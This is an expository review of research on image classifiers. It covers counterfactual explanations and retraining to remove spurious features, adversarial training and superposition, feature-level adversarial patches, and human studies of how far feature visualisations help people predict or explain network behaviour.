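Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared six methods on three datasets. The table gives their results for a classifier that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They chose the training set so that gender predicted hair colour 98% of the time.

| Method | Fidelity | Understandability | Sufficiency | Gain | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 95.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
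| DiME | 19.9 | 47.4 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 32.7 | 46.7 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 28.5 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 13.1 | 1.5 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 82.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 35.5 | 14.3 |

The fidelity column measures whether changes in the classifier's answer are non-adversarial, the understandability column measures whether few features change, and the sufficiency column measures how much the counterfactuals for one image differ. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the work, Bender and Morik (2026) checked for adversarial changes by training a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier. The edited image had to change the second network's answer as well. This is much like testing whether a patch transfers. DAE always edits in a single direction, which explains its score of zero for sufficiency. DiME, ACE and FastDiME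 follow the classifier's gradients through a diffusion model.

The gain is the share of the gap between the original accuracy and 100% that retraining with the images closes. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give it the most weight, since an unreadable pattern can fool two networks and score well for fidelity. SCE's high fidelity may partly reflect this, because it often painted masks and textures on faces.

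SCE outperformed DiDAE on a simpler task with artificial squares, with a gain of 90.6 against 77.0. On tissue slides, DiDAE's lead was within the variation between runs. The benchmark does not include DVCE, ECED or DiG-IN, and the same research group developed both leading methods.

### Spurious features in numbers

DiDAE can also rank a dictionary's directions by how often they change a classifier's answer. It uses the approximation to pick promising edits, then turns each one into a picture. An edit counts only if the real classifier's answer changes and the new picture has moved the right way along the intended direction.

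To test this, the group chose training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat". The water jet ranked first. According to the approximation, 444 edits should have changed the answer; 109 of them changed the real classifier's answer, and 92 passed the full check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 promising edits, but only four passed. Retraining on counterfactuals for the directions that a person marked as spurious raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. The larger gain on pictures without a jet is what we would expect if the classifier had depended on the jet.

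They also examined a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger cars. Graffiti, already known as a spurious feature for "freight car", ranked third. Rail tracks, a new finding, ranked second, with 40 changes of answer that passed the check, and the classifier labelled some pictures of empty track as freight cars. The evidence that retraining fixed this is weak. Average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the test set had only 28 freight cars with tracks, so getting one more of them right would raise the average by 0.9 points.

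The track edits often rearranged the whole scene, which makes it harder to tell whether the tracks alone changed the classifier's output. Copy/paste controls would help, because a researcher could add rails to photographs of passenger cars and leave everything else unchanged.

### Retraining on counterfactuals

The retraining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher decides whether each one shows the target class. If the classifier's answer for a frowning face changes to "smiling" because a watermark got darker, the teacher rejects the new answer, and CFKD adds the picture to the training set with the label "not smiling". If the mouth has changed into a smile, CFKD discards the picture. This closely resembles retraining on adversarial patches with the correct labels, except that the images are realistic and each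 starts from a particular photograph.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, where a group is a combination of class and spurious feature. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. P-ClArC removes a latent direction that represents the spurious feature, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

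They used a ResNet-18 and five datasets, with spurious features ranging from background brightness to the hospital that supplied a tissue slide. Four of the datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, the feature predicted both classes 98% of the time. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other was 98% to 2%. These sets had only 800 training images, so the rarest groups had eight each. The fifth dataset, pictures of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance. This table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, in percent:

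| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
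| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue slides, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. Its average over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% without correction.

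The other four methods need labels that show which images contain the spurious feature, and the table assumes these labels are available. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the labels with SpRAy, which groups images by their saliency maps. Even after a lot of manual work, SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine cases. In one of those five, only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there. CFKD does not need these labels, which is an advantage for someone who does not yet know what the fault is.

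However, CFKD had help from a teacher network, trained on a balanced version of the data, that stood in for a human expert. The other methods had no access to that network, and a developer who had one would have little need to correct the faulty classifier. The restriction to the original training images also put DFR at a disadvantage, since its developers recommend retraining on separate data. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

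The choice of settings adds more uncertainty because the rarest groups in most of the datasets had only two validation images each. A method with many settings could therefore look good by chance. This particularly affected RR-ClArC, whose results changed a lot with small adjustments.

On the asymmetric tissue slides, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and could not find the reason. Some edits altered the cells and others mainly changed the colour, but a pathologist is needed to judge whether an altered slide still shows a tumour.

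## What adversarial training does to features and faults

Retraining on counterfactuals needs a teacher to judge whether an altered picture still shows its original class. Adversarial training avoids that step by allowing only changes too small to affect the true class. Researchers developed it as a defence against pixel-level attacks, but it also changes which features a network learns. A variant that uses visible patterns instead of pixel noise may repair some of the faults that feature-level attacks reveal.

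### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The maximum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make, for example any shift of up to ε in each pixel value. The inner problem is an attack, which looks for the change that raises the loss most on one image. The outer problem is ordinary training on the resulting images.

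The program approximates the inner problem with projected gradient descent. It attacks every image in a batch with several small steps, updates the weights once using the attacked images and their correct labels, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. With ten-step attacks, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Gradient steps might miss the worst change and make the network seem more robust than it is. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were all similar, so a much worse change is probably hard to find with gradients, though it could still exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to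 resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

Adversarial training makes a network stop using useful features that a small change to the image can reverse, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, it nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### Features that people can recognise

The features that remain after adversarial training are easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same matching procedure as Ilyas and colleagues, adjusting one photograph to make its penultimate-layer activations in a ResNet-50 match those of another. The adjusted photograph looked like the other one when the network was robust, but still looked like the starting photograph when the network was standard.

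When changes to the pixels were then limited, the standard network's activations still came close to the target, but the robust network's did not until the limit was much larger than the one used in its training. The method also worked for photographs of things outside the training classes, which suggests that the robust features are fairly general.

Engstrom and colleagues also maximised single latents, starting from photographs or from noise. The results for the standard network usually looked meaningless. For the robust network, each latent produced the same recognisable pattern from every starting image, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the latent most. The group could add a feature to a photograph by raising its latent, without an image generator or any penalty to keep the picture natural.

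A robust network is therefore easier to inspect, but inspecting it does not explain a standard network, because the two have learned different features. Making a network easier to interpret may also make it more robust. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to keep their saliency maps stable under small changes, and this alone made the networks harder to attack.

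### Three features in two dimensions

One proposed explanation for the readable features involves superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The final layer of ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the directions that represent the classes cannot all be at right angles to each other. When two directions overlap, a change to one feature also affects the value the network computes for the other, which researchers call interference.

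*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three classes and two latents. The classes, called cat, dog and fox here, have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The network multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence for that class and adds the results to get its latents. Each class's score is the dot product of the latents and that class's direction.

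Suppose a picture contains 0.5 units of evidence for cat, 0.6 for dog and none for fox. The latents are (0.5, 0.6), and the scores are 0.5 for cat, 0.6 for dog and −0.07 for fox. An attacker adds 0.1 units of fox evidence. The latents become (0.57, 0.53), and the scores become 0.57 for cat, 0.53 for dog and 0.03 for fox. The network now classifies the picture as cat, even though the picture still contains more evidence for dog and the amount of cat evidence has not changed. With three latents, the directions could be at right angles, and the extra evidence would affect only the fox score.

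The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If the fox direction were (0.71, 0.71), adding fox evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so it would not help turn a dog into a cat. But the original picture would score 0.78 for fox despite containing no fox evidence. Superposition works well only when overlapping features rarely occur together, and an attacker can create combinations that ordinary photographs do not contain.

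### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

A real network may have thousands of overlapping features, and an attacker can push each one slightly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is why pixel-level attacks look like noise, since the features the attacks activate may have nothing in common except an overlap with the target. If they are right, the noise need not contain any motif for a person to find.

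Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild the features. These networks pack in more features when the features are sparser, meaning they are zero more often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when a network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

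Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect robustness in other ways. A second experiment therefore compared ordinary and adversarial training at the same sparsity. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined most closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

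Nobody has a list of the features in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. This should be harder when the layer packs in more features. Rebuilding errors were lower for networks with stronger adversarial training. Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. At the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 under a multi-step attack.

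The ImageNet evidence is weaker than the evidence from toy networks. A robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they vary less, regardless of how much its features overlap. The increase in active entries might occur with any unusual image, which could be tested using random noise of the same size as a control. The amount of superposition in a real network could not be changed to see whether its robustness changed, so the case that superposition causes the vulnerability rests on the toy networks.

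### Interference and the shape of an attack

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, that interference determines which changes an attack makes. In a linear network like the one in the cat and dog example, they proved that the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

where vᵢ is the direction for that piece of evidence, and w_t and w_s are the directions for the target and source classes. To turn the dog into a cat, the attacker should change the evidence for cat, dog and fox in the ratio 1 to −1 to 1.41. The largest change is to the fox evidence, although fox is neither the source nor the target.

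Attacks found with gradients were close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 in toy networks with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 in those with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the classes in the training data were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were strongly correlated, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

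The group then inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers. For each attack, they compared the predicted effect on every class score with the effect that the change in pixels should have, judging by the scores' gradients. They left out the source and target classes, because the attack pushes those two scores by design. These are the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with shifts of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

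| Width of the inserted layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strong when the layer is narrow, but the narrowness alone accounts for part of it. If a network computes ten scores from two numbers, no attack can change one score without changing most of the others.

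The last column is more informative about the cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap between the class directions but hardly improved accuracy under attack. The narrowest network kept 20% of its correct answers and the widest 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. The figures are also evidence that interference in this layer is not the main cause. Interference in earlier layers could be, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and accept that other causes may exist.

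### When robust networks use more features

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer spreads its activation over the dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

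F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. The effective number of features rose in two-class tasks, sometimes doubling, but tended to fall in ten-class tasks, by as much as 60%. Very small networks lost features on every task, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. The gain in the late layers disappeared in a version a quarter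 as wide.

The group concludes that adversarial training adds features that help resist attacks when a network has spare capacity, and removes some features when it doesn't. The evidence that capacity matters is fairly good, because the group varied a network's width while keeping the task the same. The evidence that task difficulty matters has exceptions. Some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and on three-class tasks, mild adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features while stronger training lowered it.

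This could explain the conflict with Gorton and Lewis. A toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions always has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, and a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity for ImageNet's 1,000 classes than for CIFAR-10's ten. But the two groups also measured different things. A robust network could spread its activation over more features and still be easier to rebuild, if those features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis also call their ImageNet network a ResNet-18 but describe layers with 256 to 2,048 channels, the sizes in a ResNet-50, so its actual size is uncertain. Applying both measures to the same networks, at several widths and with different numbers of ImageNet classes, would show whether capacity and task difficulty account for the disagreement.

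The increases in the number of features also complicate the idea that robust networks are easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features. If that were the reason, wide networks trained on easy tasks should be an exception, but Bereska and colleagues did not measure how readable the features were.

### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer to fit into its dimensions. The experiments use the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In one dataset, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, while an ordinary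 network kept all 100 features at the two higher levels.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design makes it likely. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input. When features are zero 90% of the time, that is about five times the value of an active weak feature and about a sixth of the value of an active strong one. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network gains little by trying to rebuild it. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. In very sparse data, both kinds of network kept every feature.

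The weak features also differ from the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict a label. These networks only rebuild their input. The result supports a simple mechanism, in which a network stops representing whatever the attacker can overwrite. It is harder to reconcile with the increases that Bereska and colleagues found. Perhaps adversarial training removes fragile features in all networks, and those with enough capacity replace them with a larger number of robust ones. Testing this would require matching individual features before and after adversarial training, which neither study did.

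### Repair with feature-level attacks

Someone who has found a visible pattern that causes a classifier to fail may want to know whether training on such patterns removes the fault. Casper and colleagues tested this with five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. For each pair, they made 1,024 images, half from each class, and added an adversarial feature to half of the images in each class. They then trained the network as a two-class classifier on these images with the correct labels.

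The balance matters because if only lions carried an adversarial patch, the network could learn that any patch means "lion". With patches on half of each class, their presence gives no information about the answer. This table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of attack:

| Class pair | Channel | Region | Patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark and grey whale | 49 | 29 | 38 | 39 |
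| Alligator and crocodile | 13 | 29 | 60 | 34 |
| Lion and tiger | 29 | 28 | 63 | 40 |
| Frying pan and wok | 32 | 39 | 68 | 47 |
| Scuba diver and snorkel | 42 | 36 | 69 | 49 |
| Average | 33 | 32 | 60 | 42 |

The gains are large, but Casper and colleagues report only the differences, some of which are implausibly large for the whole balanced set. A gain of 63 points for lions and tigers means that accuracy was at most 37% before training. Even if the network had misclassified every attacked image, it would have classified at most 74% of the plain ones correctly, which is very low for telling lions from tigers. The figures probably cover only the attacked images. If so, they do not show whether accuracy on plain images changed. It is also unclear whether the group tested the network on new images, so some of the gain could come from memorising the training set.

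Even if images of both classes carry patches equally often, the content of the patches can differ by class. The lion images presumably carried patches that push the classifier towards "tiger", and the tiger images carried patches that push it towards "lion". A network could then learn that a tiger-like patch means "lion", which would raise its accuracy on the attacked images without making it ignore the patch. To check, a researcher could paste a patch aimed at "tiger" into photographs of tigers. A properly repaired network would still classify them as tigers, while one that had learned to associate tiger-like patches with lions would tend to classify them as lions.

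The experiment also allowed only two answers. The classifier normally has 1,000, so a patch that no longer makes a lion look like a tiger might still make it look like something else. The group trained separately on each kind of attack and did not report whether training on patches helped against region attacks, or the reverse. They also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues generates new attacks after every update of the weights. New patches made against the retrained network could still succeed.

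Adversarial training with feature-level patches would be slow if the patches had to be remade after every update. At ten minutes per patch, covering every ordered pair of ImageNet classes would take about 19 years on a single machine, and the patches would be out of date as soon as the weights changed. Repairing one known fault takes far fewer patches, so this kind of training suits targeted repairs better than general protection.

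The most important missing test uses natural objects. Carter and colleagues had already found that the baseball and the noodles cause the mistakes for two of the pairs in the table. Casper and colleagues could have pasted these objects into new photographs and tested the network on them before and after the training. If the retrained network still made these mistakes, it would have learned to resist generated patches without losing the association that the patches are meant to reveal.

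### Pixel-level robustness and visible faults

Ordinary adversarial training would be a more convenient repair if it also protected against visible features, but its guarantee covers only changes within the limit set for training. The most robust ImageNet networks that Gorton and Lewis studied were trained against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 5. Changing each of the 9,408 colour values in a patch of 56 by 56 pixels by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a change with a length of about 29. Resistance to smaller changes might carry over to larger ones, but the training doesn't ensure this. Casper and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training in general, and expect training on more kinds of attack to produce more robust networks.

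Some visible faults may also survive adversarial training, because it discourages features that a small change can reverse, whether or not they have anything to do with the class. A jet of water next to a fireboat is large and hard to erase with faint noise, so a network can keep using it. The network might even rely on it more once training has removed more fragile clues. The counterfactuals that Augustin and colleagues made are consistent with this, since known spurious features appeared more reliably for the robust classifier than for the two standard ones. Those networks differed in design as well as training, so robustness may not be the reason.

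A cleaner test would compare two ResNet-50s that differ only in whether they had adversarial training. A researcher could optimise new patches against each network and paste the same natural objects into the same photographs for both. If fewer patches fooled the adversarially trained network but the natural objects fooled both equally often, that would mean the training had made the associations harder to exploit without removing them.

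## What a successful attack does and does not explain

If a natural object still fools a classifier after retraining, that suggests an association survived. This inference treats a successful attack as evidence of what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues defend it by arguing that being able to exploit a classifier's mistake shows an understanding of it. A plausible interpretation of a generated patch is weak evidence, because anyone can look at a patch and think of one. But to design a copy/paste attack by hand, a person has to understand the mistake well enough to cause it with new material. A successful attack supports the person's interpretation because the attack could have failed.

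Stephen Casper repeated the argument in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). The host, Daniel Filan, added an example from the board game Go. His colleagues had trained a program to beat the best Go networks, though it was otherwise a weak player. A decent human player could copy its strategy, which Filan took as a good sign that people had understood something about the networks.

However, copying a strategy takes less understanding than adapting it. A person could repeat winning moves without knowing why they work, or paste one photograph of a traffic light into many pictures of bees without knowing which of its features matter. A successful attack is stronger evidence of understanding when an interpretation led someone to an object that nobody had tried.

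A program can exploit a classifier without anyone interpreting how the classifier works, as every pixel-level attack does. SNAFUE is a less obvious example, because it finds photographs that fool the classifier before anyone has described them. Its success supports an interpretation only once a person has described what the photographs share and correctly predicted that another object will also fool the classifier.

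### How much one success is worth

A successful attack is stronger evidence for an interpretation if the attack would rarely have worked had the interpretation been wrong. Suppose a researcher initially gives an interpretation a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that a suitable object has a 60% chance of fooling the classifier if the interpretation is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the first object tried fools the classifier, the probability that the interpretation is right rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

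If the researcher can try ten objects and needs only one success, a right interpretation almost always succeeds, but a wrong one also succeeds 65% of the time, so a success raises the probability that the interpretation is right only to 61%. Reporting every attempt gives stronger evidence, because a wrong interpretation would produce six or more successes out of ten only about once in 7,000 times, if the attempts are independent.

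A wrong interpretation can still lead to successful attacks, which this calculation doesn't account for. If the dark casing of the traffic light made the classifier answer "fly", someone who thought the coloured circles were responsible would succeed just as often with the same traffic light.

### Four claims about a bee and a traffic light

When Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, a ResNet-50 classified the result as a fly with 97% confidence. Someone could draw four conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence:

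- A traffic light can change this classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly".
- The coloured circles cause the change.
- The classifier relies on coloured circles when it classifies ordinary photographs.
- The resulting errors matter to people who use the classifier.

The altered photograph shows that a traffic light can change the classifier's answer, at least for that photograph of a bee. To find out whether this is true of bees in general, we would need to test bee photographs chosen without regard to their results.

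Control patches, such as the grey traffic light, are needed to show that the coloured circles are the cause. The cause might also be a combination of circles and casing. Suppose that coloured circles alone add three "fly" answers out of 50, an empty casing adds two, and the whole traffic light adds 21. The circles would then matter mostly when they appear in a dark casing.

It is harder to test whether the classifier relies on coloured circles in ordinary photographs, because pasting adds something that is not usually there. A better test is to remove something. The association may come from the round, reddish eyes of flies. To check this, a researcher could turn the eyes grey in 50 photographs of flies and, in a second copy of each photograph, turn an equal area of the body grey. If the classifier got 40 of the originals right, 38 of the copies with grey bodies and 25 of the copies with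 grey eyes, that would be good evidence that it uses eye colour. If it also got 38 right with grey eyes, it might still use eye colour but not need it when the wings are visible.

Unaltered photographs can help too, though ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Suppose 12 of the bee photographs contain something round and brightly coloured, and the classifier labels two of those 12 and one of the other 38 as flies. The error rates are 17% and 3%, but if three errors fell at random among the 50 photographs, at least two would be in the group of 12 about one time in seven.

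How much the fault matters in practice depends partly on where people use the classifier and partly on which property of the traffic light is responsible. An app that identifies insects might receive 100,000 photographs of bees a month and already label 6% of them as flies. If one photograph in 10,000 includes a traffic light, and a traffic light raises the error rate by 42 percentage points, the fault causes about four extra errors a month, on top of the existing 6,000. But if round, colourful flowers have the same effect, raising the error rate by 4 points, and appear in one photograph in 20, they cause 200 extra errors.

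These frequencies don't matter if someone wants the classifier to fail, since they can put the object in every picture. The number of errors is also a poor measure of some faults. Developers might object to a link between light skin and the label "bikini" even if it rarely changed the classifier's answer.

### Patterns that nobody notices

Optimisation adjusts everything in a generated patch, including details that people overlook. A patch that shows coloured circles might therefore fool the classifier with a faint texture instead. Testing with natural objects is meant to rule this out, because nobody optimised the photograph of the traffic light against the network and it is unlikely to contain the same texture.

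This is a good answer when a person picks the object and tries only a few photographs. It is weaker for SNAFUE, which chooses ten photographs from about a quarter of a million. Ordinary photographs do contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, and such a large search could pick out photographs in which those patterns are unusually strong. To check, a researcher could replace the photograph with a flat drawing of the object, a blurred copy and a new picture from another camera. If all three work, a faint pattern in the original file is probably not why the attack succeeded.

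Even then, the test does not explain why the generated patch worked. The traffic light might work because of its circles, while the patch worked because of its texture. The association between circles and flies would still be real, but the researcher would have found it partly by luck.

### What the generator leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues criticize readable explanations more generally. Many methods impose a prior, a built-in preference for certain kinds of picture, so that the results make sense to people. They argue that such priors hide predictive features that the model uses. They conclude that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

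An image generator is a very strong prior because it limits the attack to features it can draw. Suppose coloured circles add 2 points to the "fly" score of a class of pictures, and a fine texture that BigGAN cannot draw adds 3. Every generated patch will show circles, and copy/paste tests will confirm that circles matter. But circles account for only two-fifths of the effect, so a developer who removed the association with them would leave most of the fault in place.

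Pasting natural objects into images therefore protects against false explanations, but an explanation that passes this test may still be incomplete. That matters less for a diagnostic tool than for a complete theory of the network, because a developer can act on one true association without knowing the others, as long as nobody presents it as the whole explanation.

Weaker priors make the pictures harder to interpret. In the competition run by Casper and colleagues, Prototype Generation used few constraints and came last of the four entries in the survey, although the weak prior may not be the only reason.

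Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion may be too strong if "meaningful to people" covers more than everyday visual descriptions. In the AXRP interview, Filan compared non-robust features to a mathematical pattern that looks random until someone proves a theorem that explains it. Casper thought this kind of understanding was possible but would probably need different basic terms, such as particular perturbations instead of objects and colours. A patch that a person describes in a few words does not provide this kind of understanding.

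### Knowing what to look for

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress. Feature-level attacks are open to the same problem because someone who knows that a patch targets "fly" will more readily see insect eyes in a pair of round blobs.

This bias affects which interpretations researchers propose more than whether their tests succeed. The classifier's output for a pasted traffic light doesn't depend on what the researcher expected, but a researcher who is satisfied with "coloured circles" as an explanation may never test the dark casing.

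Having people describe the patches without knowing the target helps, and a researcher can learn more by mixing in patches aimed at other classes. If eight people in ten mention coloured circles in the patches for "fly" and only one in ten mentions them in the other patches, the circles are probably related to flies. If seven in ten also mention them in the other patches, it is more likely that the generator tends to produce circles whatever the target.

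### Do synthetic images help people predict a network?

Two experiments measured how much people learn from feature visualisations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied channels throughout GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel, either optimised pictures or the photographs that most strongly raised or lowered its activation. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

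The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. If they guessed whenever they could not tell which answer was right, they could tell in 64% of cases with synthetic images and 84% with natural ones.

In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones under similar conditions. Participants familiar with such networks did no better than the others. Using channels that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret didn't help much either, so selective examples in publications are probably not the main problem.

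Borowski and colleagues included natural photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to outperform the synthetic images. The task may have favoured the photographs, because the test images were also natural photographs that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly. They reply that people want explanations of how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at isolating a cause. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and a nose, whereas optimisation might produce only the part the channel responds to.

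Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. The study recruited 323 people online, assigned each to one kind of reference image, and asked them to choose the copy with the higher activation.

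| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, blurred or a mixture | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. A rule that ignored the network and chose the copy whose main object was less covered scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the recruits, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some channels were much easier than others, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Covering a feature with a square is a crude way to remove it, and smaller or better-fitting masks might have given clearer results.

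### Networks altered to give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that made a unit respond to one thing in photographs and display another when someone visualised it. Suppose the unit should respond to feathers but display a donut. Its activation is

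max(0, donut − k · n) + max(0, feather − k · (1 − n))

where "donut" and "feather" are the activations of two existing units and k is a large constant. The value n comes from an added detector, which gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture that is being optimised.

With k set to 100, consider a photograph with a feather activation of 8 and a donut activation of 1. Here n is 1, so the donut term is zero and the unit's activation is 8. During optimisation n is 0, so the feather term is zero and only a more donut-like picture raises the activation. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. When the group used the circuit to alter every visualisation in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

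They also fooled a ResNet-50 without a detector, by adding computations that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that optimisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then gave almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few networks contain such a circuit, so the group also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations from a class visualisation with those from photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 the level between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

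Geirhos and colleagues concluded that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The visualisations' unusual colours and textures could account for some of the difference in how the network processes the two kinds of image, particularly in early layers. Repeating the comparison with paintings or drawings of the class would show how much of the difference is due to style.

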